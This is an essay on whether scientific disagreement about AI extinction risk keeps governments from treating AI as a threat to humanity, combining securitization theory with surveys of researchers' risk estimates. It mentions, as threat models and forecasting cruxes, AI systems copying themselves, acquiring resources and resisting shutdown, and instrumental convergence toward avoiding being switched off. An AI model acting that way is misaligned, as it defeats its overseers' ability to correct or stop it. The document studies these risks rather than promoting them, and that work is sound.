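# Scientific disagreement about AI catastrophic risk as an obstacle to securitization

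## What does treating AI as a threat to humanity require, and where do scientists come in?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. International relations scholars use the term to explain why governments suspend ordinary rules for some dangers, such as terrorism, and handle others through budgets and regulation. They call the process macrosecuritization when a speaker argues for protecting humanity, or some other very large collective, rather than a single state.

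Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent candidate for treatment as a threat to humanity. Some leading researchers warn that it could cause human extinction, while others of equal standing reject the warning. Governments have mostly declined to treat AI as a danger on that scale. The scientists' public disagreement may be what allows them to decline, or they might decline anyway because AI could bring wealth and power and a rival might develop it first. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what accepting such a threat would involve and where, if anywhere, scientists play a part.

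### The parts of a securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of security studies, gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, whom they call the securitizing actor, claims that something threatens the existence of a referent object, the thing in need of protection. The speaker also says the matter is urgent and asks for exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. This is a securitizing move. Under the 1998 book's definition, an issue is securitized only when the audience, meaning those whose acceptance the claim needs, accepts the claim, as recounted in the review *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016).

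Securitization succeeds when a portrayal of something as a threat persuades people, whether or not the threat exists (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*). A community can therefore securitize something harmless or ignore something lethal, so the success or failure of warnings about AI would not show whether the scientists who give them are right.

The audience is the least developed part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka complain that its founders never specified how an observer would recognize acceptance, and they describe later attempts to fill the gap. Mark Salter divides the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal support, using the example of Tony Blair, who took Britain into Iraq in 2003 with Parliament's consent but without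 public opinion behind him. Researchers who warn that AI could cause extinction are speakers, but their colleagues are also an audience, and a claim those colleagues reject may have lost credibility by the time it reaches ministers. Roe's case suggests, however, that a government can go ahead with a divided public if it has the support of the audience whose formal consent it needs.

A change in policy is the obvious sign of acceptance, though policies change by degrees. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer a usable distinction between normal politics and measures that depend on securitization. They count President Biden's 2023 executive order as normal politics. It required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already have similar duties. But they think a regime in which a government or an international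 agency registers, monitors and controls every system above a given capability would probably need securitization first.

### Why humanity is a difficult thing to secure

The Copenhagen School at first concentrated on states and similar groups. Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that it did so because states can easily construct one another as threats, whereas claims about the whole international system struggle to find an audience. They introduced macrosecuritization to describe securitization above the level of states. Humanity is a difficult case because it has no parliament to accept a claim, no ministry to act on it, and no obvious enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states and civilizations are more durable referent objects partly because a clearly defined opponent strengthens their sense of identity.

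Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears built on this foundation in his dissertation to explain why states often do too little about dangers to all humankind. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the dissertation's abstract. Sears argues that because no world body can speak or act for humanity, the great powers decide among themselves how to treat such dangers. Their leaders weigh two competing accounts of security. "Humanity securitization" presents the species as in danger and the powers as sharing an interest in acting, while "national securitization" presents the nation as in danger from another nation. If the national account prevails, leaders fear their rival more than the common threat, and macrosecuritization fails.

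Sears names three variables that determine which account holds: how stable the distribution of power among states is; what interests domestic speakers pursue and how much power they have over state audiences; and what political leaders believe about threats. Scientific agreement is not one of them, but it could affect the last two, because scientists are sometimes among the domestic speakers and leaders form their beliefs partly on advice. Still, Sears allows that rivalry could prevail even if every expert agreed.

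Sears tested his theory on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), on the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and on AI from 2014. He wanted to explain why, as Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield summarizes it in *Nathan Sears* (2023), the great powers came to accept nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats that call for extraordinary action, but not climate change, biodiversity loss or AI. Belfield questions how Sears classified some cases. He finds it odd to count the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history after signing it. The limits on anti-ballistic missiles also seem to him to be a success that Sears left out. Sears finished before the most prominent public warnings of extinction from AI in 2023, so his work provides little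 evidence about how governments respond when many scientists give such warnings at once and others contradict them.

### Two claims about AI, and what each asks for

"AI threatens humanity" and "a rival's AI threatens our nation" both present AI as a matter of survival, but they call for different responses. If the technology is dangerous whoever builds it, the sensible response is to slow down or stop at some point and let others verify this. The rival government becomes a partner whose restraint one needs. If the danger is the rival, the response is to build faster, keep the work secret and bring in the military, and any restraint on one's own side helps the opponent. Sears (2020) argued in *Existential security* that the national security frame could make threats to humanity worse. This happens with AI because each state's protective measures give the other a reason to hurry.

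Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the two claims in 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. Most of the technical and scientific texts took humanity as the referent object. Government texts mostly took the nation, though their tones differed. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its 2019 report. Of the passages the researchers coded in that report, 10.67% concerned militarization and 3.34% regulation, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in Biden's executive order. These counts measure vocabulary, and a commission on national security was bound to write about rivals. Still, Sears's theory predicts the gap between scientists and officials. By 2024 another advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, was recommending a program modeled on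 the Manhattan Project to speed up development of artificial general intelligence.

The claim that AI threatens a nation and the claim that it threatens humanity sometimes support the same policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government worried only about its own citizens might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make people elsewhere safer too. It might also make companies guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained system) against Chinese theft, which would help keep them from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons for national reasons before it negotiated a treaty. The two claims diverge most over how fast to build the most capable systems and whether to build them at all. The extinction warning is also mainly relevant to these questions.

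### Why the danger needs scientists

Voters and ministers know from experience what a war or an epidemic is. Nobody has experienced an AI system escaping human control and destroying humanity, and once it happened it would be too late to act. The case for acting therefore has to rest on an argument about how such systems work and what they would do. Most voters and ministers cannot check that argument themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe.

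The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of this kind of dependence. His *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization* (Haas 1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in their domain. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy enterprise. Governments turn to such groups under uncertainty because they lack an account of the physical or social process at work and of the likely consequences of acting on it. Without that account, leaders may not know what their own interests are. They often seek advice only after a crisis, though Haas adds that a scientific finding can itself be the shock that prompts them.

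By this definition, AI researchers as a whole are probably not one epistemic community. They share training and methods, but Haas says that a common faith in scientific method is not enough, since people who have it can read ambiguous data differently. An epistemic community is held together by belief in particular truths. On extinction risk, there may be one community that warns of it, with scattered opponents, or two rival communities.

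Haas wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, governments have tended to settle issues more on political than on technical merits. Politics might still favor action, however, and experts can have influence without being unanimous. According to Adler (1992) in *The emergence of cooperation*, the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were a collection of factions that shared common ground against their rivals. The theory also rests on a rather narrow base. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) observed that the concept had evolved little since 1992 and that most research had covered only groups of scientists.

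### Four routes from dissent to refusal

Expert dissent, meaning public disagreement among qualified researchers, could help to block macrosecuritization in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

The simplest route is through belief. People who hear that experts disagree conclude that the danger is less likely, or that nobody knows, and become unwilling to pay for protection. Officials may reason the same way. If so, telling randomly chosen people that experts agree should raise both their belief in the danger and their support for costly measures, and telling them that experts disagree should lower both. Over time, belief should follow scientific opinion, and policy should follow belief. If the public already fears AI but the government does nothing, that would be evidence against this route, at least for voters.

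Dissent might instead serve as a pretext. Haas notes a school of thought on which leaders defer to technical advice only when it helps them pursue ends they already have. An official who has decided against restraint because of what it would sacrifice can say that the science is unsettled and avoid defending the real reason. The same government would then probably demand certainty about extinction while acting on equally contested forecasts of AI's economic or military benefits. It would probably also keep refusing after the dispute ended, with a new justification. It is hard to establish whether the pretext affects the outcome. If officials could refuse without an excuse and without consequences, dissent would make no difference. It is an obstacle only if some of them would have given way without it. Evidence for that might come from private records, or from cases where scientists presented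 a united position and a government found its refusal harder to maintain.

A third possibility is that disagreement weakens the findings of assessment bodies, the groups of scientists whom governments mandate to review the evidence and report what is known. A body whose members disagree may publish a hedged finding, one that reports a range of views or an uncertainty without judging how likely the danger is. Such a finding gives little support to a diplomat who wants a treaty. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry 2023) describes a threat as direct and looming, and a risk as a condition that makes some later harm possible. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that the language of threat justifies exceptional measures, while the language of risk justifies only precautions. Hedging turns a threat into a risk and so weakens the case for exceptional measures. If this happens, official assessments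 would be more cautious than many of their own contributors, their wording would soften where contributors disagree, and negotiators would cite firm findings and pass over hedged ones.

The last route involves coordination among states that already believe in the danger. To agree on restraint they need a point at which to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent proponents of the extinction warning, have an image for the difficulty, which *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* quotes in a discussion of nuclear weapons and AI. Competing companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them five times richer, except that the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A little arithmetic shows why the darkness matters. Let *b* be what a climber gains from the next rung, *L* what it loses if the ladder explodes, and *p* the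 probability that the next rung is the top one. A climber that weighs only its own expected gains and losses will go on as long as

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *L*.

If governments knew which step in AI development would cause a catastrophe, they would all stop before it. If nobody knows, the risk of each step may look small, and development continues. If experts dispute the risk, the government that trusts the lowest estimate continues, and the others have to watch it get richer or follow. This is threshold uncertainty: not knowing how much restraint is needed to avoid a catastrophe. It differs from doubt about whether there is a danger at all, because it would remain even if scientists agreed unanimously that continued development ends in catastrophe. If threshold uncertainty is the obstacle, governments convinced of the danger will still fail to agree on a limit, and cooperation will improve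 once somebody locates the threshold, without any change in how seriously anyone takes the threat.

### The rival explanation

The main alternative view is that rivalry and cost determine the outcome, and that the state of scientific opinion matters little. Sears's theory is the version that applies most directly to AI. Haas accepts part of this view, since he expected the distribution of power to limit what any expert community could achieve. Rabitz, who studies how states regulate new technologies, argues that uncertainty and the uneven distribution of material capacities together prevent robust cooperation while a technology is new.

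If rivalry and cost drive governments' decisions, we would expect governments to refuse expensive restraint even when scientists agree, and to accept cheap restraint even when scientists disagree. We would also expect officials to cite competition in private, whatever they say in public. To distinguish this explanation from one based on scientific disagreement, we need cases where scientific agreement and national interest favored different policies, or where one changed and the other didn't. Such cases are fairly rare. The ozone treaty, for instance, is informative only if we can date both the scientific agreement and the fall in the cost of acting.

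The two explanations can also both be true at different times. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarizes *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work. It argues that when the atomic bomb was first built, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat, and by the time they widely recognized the danger, states had arranged their defenses around the weapon and it had become hard to give up. On this account, early disagreement matters a great deal because it uses up the period when states could still easily refuse the technology, and later agreement comes too late to help. A historian who looked only at the later period would see interests blocking action and wrongly conclude that dissent had never mattered.

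### Whether success would be desirable

Calling scientific disagreement an "obstacle" implies that macrosecuritization is worth having, which Hobson and Corry doubt. They ask who gets to define the humanity in need of protection, and point to a history in which powerful states excluded some people from the category and committed violence in its name. Treating humanity as having a single interest also hides the fact that some people produce extreme risks and others bear them. They fear that, in practice, a global security elite would take the emergency measures meant to protect the species, and would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They think extending security from present threats to possible risks makes this worse, because possible risks have no natural limit. As a warning, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", an argument about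 dangerous inventions that leads to pervasive planetary surveillance.

Sears recognized this concern. Belfield quotes him asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitting that his own work obscured differences. He could also have replied that he proposed mutual restraint and resilience, and that the national alternative also involves emergency powers. But restraint needs enforcement, and a body able to stop anyone on earth from training a powerful AI system would hold a great deal of power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor ordinary risk regulation, without routine appeals to survival. For anyone who shares these worries, a scientific dispute that keeps governments from declaring an emergency may be beneficial, at least while it is unclear whether the emergency is real.

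## How far do AI researchers disagree about extinction risk, and why?

If scientific dissent lets governments decline to treat AI as a threat to humanity, it matters how many researchers dissent and what they dispute. A few famous people dominate the public argument. Surveys of the wider profession suggest that researchers disagree greatly about how large the danger is, but much less about whether to take it seriously.

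### The public positions

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, lists among the signatories the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three companies in that race: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 300 AI scientists signed, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book warning of extinction from AI. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so researchers who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. The list also doesn't show who refused, since a name may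 be missing because the researcher disagreed, disliked petitions or never received the invitation.

Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has said that by his independent assessment, the odds of AI killing everyone are above 50%. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", which need not mean extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that argues for a halt, quotes Bengio's estimate beside Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong on the scale of civilization. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction above 10%, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

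Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the risk is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites them to show how far apart prominent researchers are. Both men explained their reasons at length on the Lex Fridman podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the podcast's interviews into premises and conclusions.

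LeCun expects people to develop powerful AI gradually and to correct it as they go. He argues that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures. An AI system that tries to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also argues that advances spread through the industry too fast for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, while the system rewrote itself, and that a fatal mistake would leave no second chance. Both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could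 recover from a failure.

Andrew Ng, another well-known machine learning researcher, also rejects the warning. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) fit neither side. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they doubt that superintelligence would transform society on its own, because people and organizations change slowly, which holds back the effects of any technology. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet and opposes thinking of it as like a new species.

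Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. Kapoor and his colleagues take that possibility seriously and have begun to test it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, and the group plans to repeat the trials as models improve. They want societies to become more resilient to many kinds of AI harm, and they see alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as only one of several defenses. A newspaper might well list them with LeCun as skeptics, though they would probably support a good deal of government action unrelated to extinction.

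### Estimates from the wider profession

In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the data and found that answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

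A mean so far above the median indicates that some respondents gave very high figures. The lower half must have averaged between 0% and 5%, so the upper half averaged between 27% and 32%. The question also set no date and combined two outcomes, so someone who thought AI might well take permanent control of the world but would probably not kill everyone had to give a single figure covering both.

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for the full automation of every occupation only by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, since occupations are made up of tasks. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace's team worded the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and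 Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing, anchoring and selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected specifically to the framing of the extinction question.

Who chooses to respond may matter even more. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, which he describes as normal for AI experts, so the great majority of people who receive such a questionnaire ignore it. Some may find questions about extinction silly, and others may be busy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case of self-selection, an audience at Harvard that had chosen to attend a discussion of AI and extinction. Before the event began, they answered an adapted version of Grace's question. The mean was 50.5%, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band.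 But they also answered more than two years after Grace's survey, when AI had become much more capable.

Newer evidence mostly covers researchers' attitudes rather than their probability estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is striking if it holds for the profession, because slowing down is costly and many of these researchers earn their living from the technology. Still, a researcher might want to slow down because of unemployment or cyberattacks, so the survey answer does not measure respondents' views on extinction.

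Chatbots' answers vary less than researchers' do. Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. He doubts that these are independent judgments. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models were probably averaging what people have written. A voter or official who relied on them would wrongly believe that human researchers had reached a consensus.

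### Possible, probable or important

People who argue about extinction risk from AI may disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all, how likely that is, or whether the risk deserves attention ahead of other problems. A word such as "skeptic" can describe someone who doubts any of these, so the three positions are easy to confuse.

Only a minority of researchers seem to deny outright that AI could ever become dangerous enough to cause extinction. One of Field's respondents thought that neural networks could never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which his questionnaire defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research. Only 27% of his sample agreed that existing methods could produce it. But people who doubt today's methods may still expect better ones, and the 42% who agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about" were making a claim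 about timing.

Researchers disagree very widely about probability, which is the kind of disagreement Grace's survey measured. A single researcher can also hold mixed views. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The best evidence on how important AI researchers consider extinction risk comes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 of them, analyzed in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted thousands of replies by hand. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat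 of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes, "Our survey suggests not".

That conclusion is compatible with Grace's numbers. People tend to answer an open question with whatever bothers them most. Someone who would give extinction a 5% chance if pressed might still write "misinformation", because they already see it every day. The fieldwork also took place in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared. The London survey does show that extinction was not foremost in most researchers' minds. Critics of the warning often want to keep it that way, and Scientific American reports their complaint that speculation about the future draws attention from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

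Field's survey shows most clearly that a researcher's answer to one of the three questions doesn't settle their answers to the others. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, assuming the same people answered each. The two views are consistent, since someone can think the alarm is exaggerated and still think professionals should work on the problem.

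A small calculation shows how far this sort of agreement goes. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* and would avert a catastrophe whose cost is *L*. It is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *c* / *L*.

For a cheap precaution, such as paying for safety research, *c*/*L* may be a tiny fraction of 1%, so a person who puts the risk at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% will give the same advice. For a worldwide halt to AI development, *c* is much larger. If *c*/*L* were 10%, the same two people would give opposite advice. The 77% in Field's sample were endorsing something for which *c* is almost zero. Macrosecuritization calls for exceptional measures, and for these the size of *p* matters a great deal. Scientific disagreement is therefore a legitimate reason for a government to cite when it turns down a halt, but it would be a weak excuse for turning down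 a research budget.

### Where specialists in AI risk diverge

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that concentrated on people who study AI's harms. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries. Each participant rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were.

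They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. "Catastrophe" here includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. That threshold is far below extinction, which makes these figures less alarming than they look beside Grace's. Because the 24 risks overlap, Saeri's team warn against combining them into one overall probability. For the same period, forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths have produced estimates from 0.01% to 0.35%.

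Most participants on the panel expected the typical harm from AI to be "substantial", but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic harm, most of all on AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralization of power. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to a lack of historical data on risks such as catastrophic misalignment, whereas estimates for cybercrime can draw on past cases. The answers on AI welfare are harder to interpret because the harm scale did not include harm to AI systems. Participants read one another's reasons over three rounds, which revealed these differences but did not resolve them.

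The panel is not a neutral sample, because people needed experience or publications in AI risk and governance to qualify, which leaves out most researchers who think the subject is overblown. Of the 826 people invited through channels the team could track, 163 took part, and others volunteered through a public form. Saeri's team acknowledge that these volunteers may worry more than experts in general. Even so, people who take AI risk seriously enough to make a career of it disagree about catastrophe, so the dispute is not just between the safety community and everyone else.

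### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, tested whether long and careful discussion would bring people who disagreed about AI risk together, as it should if they disagreed only because they had never heard the other side out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The skeptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two specialists in AI.

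Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if humanity died out, or if the world economy or population collapsed to a small fraction of its present size and stayed there for at least a million years. At the start, the median skeptic said 0.1% and the median worried participant said 25%. Participants read background material, debated online and by video, and tried to find out why they differed. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. At the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, so the median worried participant still thought a catastrophe more than 160 times as likely as the median skeptic did. Some of the change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the new attention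 that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Rosenberg's team then looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The arithmetic behind these is simple. If *C* is the event, a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal a weighted average of two future ones:

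P(catastrophe) = P(*C*) × P(catastrophe | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(catastrophe | not *C*).

In one of the report's examples, a skeptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks *C* has a 20% chance of happening. The skeptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if *C* happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, so the average weighted by probability is still about 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41). Although *C* is a fairly informative crux in this example, the skeptic's estimate would stay below 4% even if *C* happened.

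One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Either result would tend to narrow the disagreement, because skeptics would become more worried if the group found these abilities and the worried would become less so if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the typical pair of opponents, the expected gap shrank from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about a twentieth. The participants therefore did not expect the evidence of the next seven years to settle their argument.

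The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad. The skeptics were therefore not dismissing AI as harmless, but because the question changed both the period and the range of harms, the figures don't show that the groups agreed about extinction in the long run. The skeptics put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at 90%, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

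These dates reflected general beliefs about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that things usually change slowly, and the worried participants from the extinctions of other large mammals when humans arrived on most continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see a system do something dangerous first. Another good predictor of whether people would change their minds was whether others in their group did.

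Koçak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the podcast interviews. They found that the disagreements came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Values played a larger part when the guests discussed whether AI companions were good for people. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and language models did most of the classifying. Still, both studies suggest that people on each side want much the same future but disagree about what will happen. Evidence could in principle change their expectations, but it may arrive late.

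Some skeptics also see the gap between 0.12% and 20% as less important than its size suggests. One told Rosenberg's team that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance. So by 2023, some of the people a government might have quoted as dissenters thought the risk justified action even at their own low estimates.

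### Is skepticism a matter of not knowing the arguments?

Field thinks unfamiliarity with AI safety research explains part of the disagreement. He asked respondents how well they knew several terms from that research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. This idea is central to the case that AI might become dangerous without anyone intending it. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who were less familiar with the terms tended to be less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

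A skeptic can reasonably reply that the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program in which Field did his study, and they would score high on both knowledge and concern. The more worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

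Field's own experiment also counts against his explanation. Respondents read a short text, either an argument about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and neither changed opinions much. One short text can't teach people much, but the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent a median of 80 hours learning about the issue, could restate the arguments accurately, and ended with a risk estimate of 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may explain why many researchers have no considered opinion, but it doesn't explain why well-informed skeptics think the risk is low.

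Many of these say that the arguments are not scientific. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one of Field's respondents wrote about the text they had read, and another objected to predicting the future by extending lines on a graph. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites researchers who dispute the scientific standing of claims about AGI in general. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a fuller case in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He grants that AI has made extraordinary advances in his field and that programs can now improve parts of their own machinery, but he denies that this amounts to a process that could sustain itself without people. He points out that biologists have made many of the components of life in the laboratory but, after seventy years, still can't assemble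 them into a living cell. He thinks it is up to those who predict an intelligence explosion to explain how it would work.

Critics are partly right that claims about extinction risk are untestable. No experiment can show whether 5% is a better estimate than 20%. But the argument that AI could cause extinction rests on smaller, testable claims, such as that capable systems will resist being shut down or that they can automate research. Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration accepted some of these as relevant, and Kapoor and his colleagues are testing another. The reassuring forecasts are no easier to test. For example, LeCun's belief that defensive AI will keep up with offensive AI is also a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

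### Whose opinion counts

The amount of disagreement among experts depends partly on who counts as an expert. Field quotes Yampolskiy's view that most AI researchers specialize in a narrow branch such as computer vision, and are no more experts on AI safety than an ordinary software developer is on cybersecurity. On this view, the median of 5% in Grace's survey comes largely from people without expertise in safety, and one should instead ask those who study the danger full time. But people rarely devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible, so a survey of safety researchers will find concern largely because of who chooses to enter the field. This selection effect doesn't show that their concern is mistaken.

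Superforecasters have no such stake, and they have a record that others can check. They tend to give lower figures than specialists. Kauk notes that in an earlier tournament the two groups' estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten, and Saeri and colleagues concede that their specialists may be less well calibrated for this reason. However, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, usually about events with precedents. It is unknown whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that surveys the same experts repeatedly, which may help a little by showing who changes their mind in response to evidence and who was right about the near future.

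Governments also listen to people who aren't AI researchers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected systems resembling AGI within a few years, and a sizable minority feared that AI would escape human control. These respondents know much less about neural networks than LeCun does, but they may know more about how states and armies behave under pressure. The forecasts depend on both subjects, so no single profession has all the relevant expertise. An official can therefore find a qualified group to support almost any estimate from a tenth of a percent upward, and even a government that has never studied the dispute can easily use dissent as a pretext.

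### Disagreement as a sign of an immature science

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the skeptics in their supplement that the lack of consensus is itself evidence that nobody understands AI very well, since experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine works. In most fields, immaturity is reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because building one requires a detailed understanding of how it works. AI is different because companies "grow" their systems by training them on data and can make them more capable without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists producing larger and larger explosions while still disagreeing about basic principles. If two of the three most decorated physicists warned of a disaster, they argue, the third's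 confidence would not be very reassuring.

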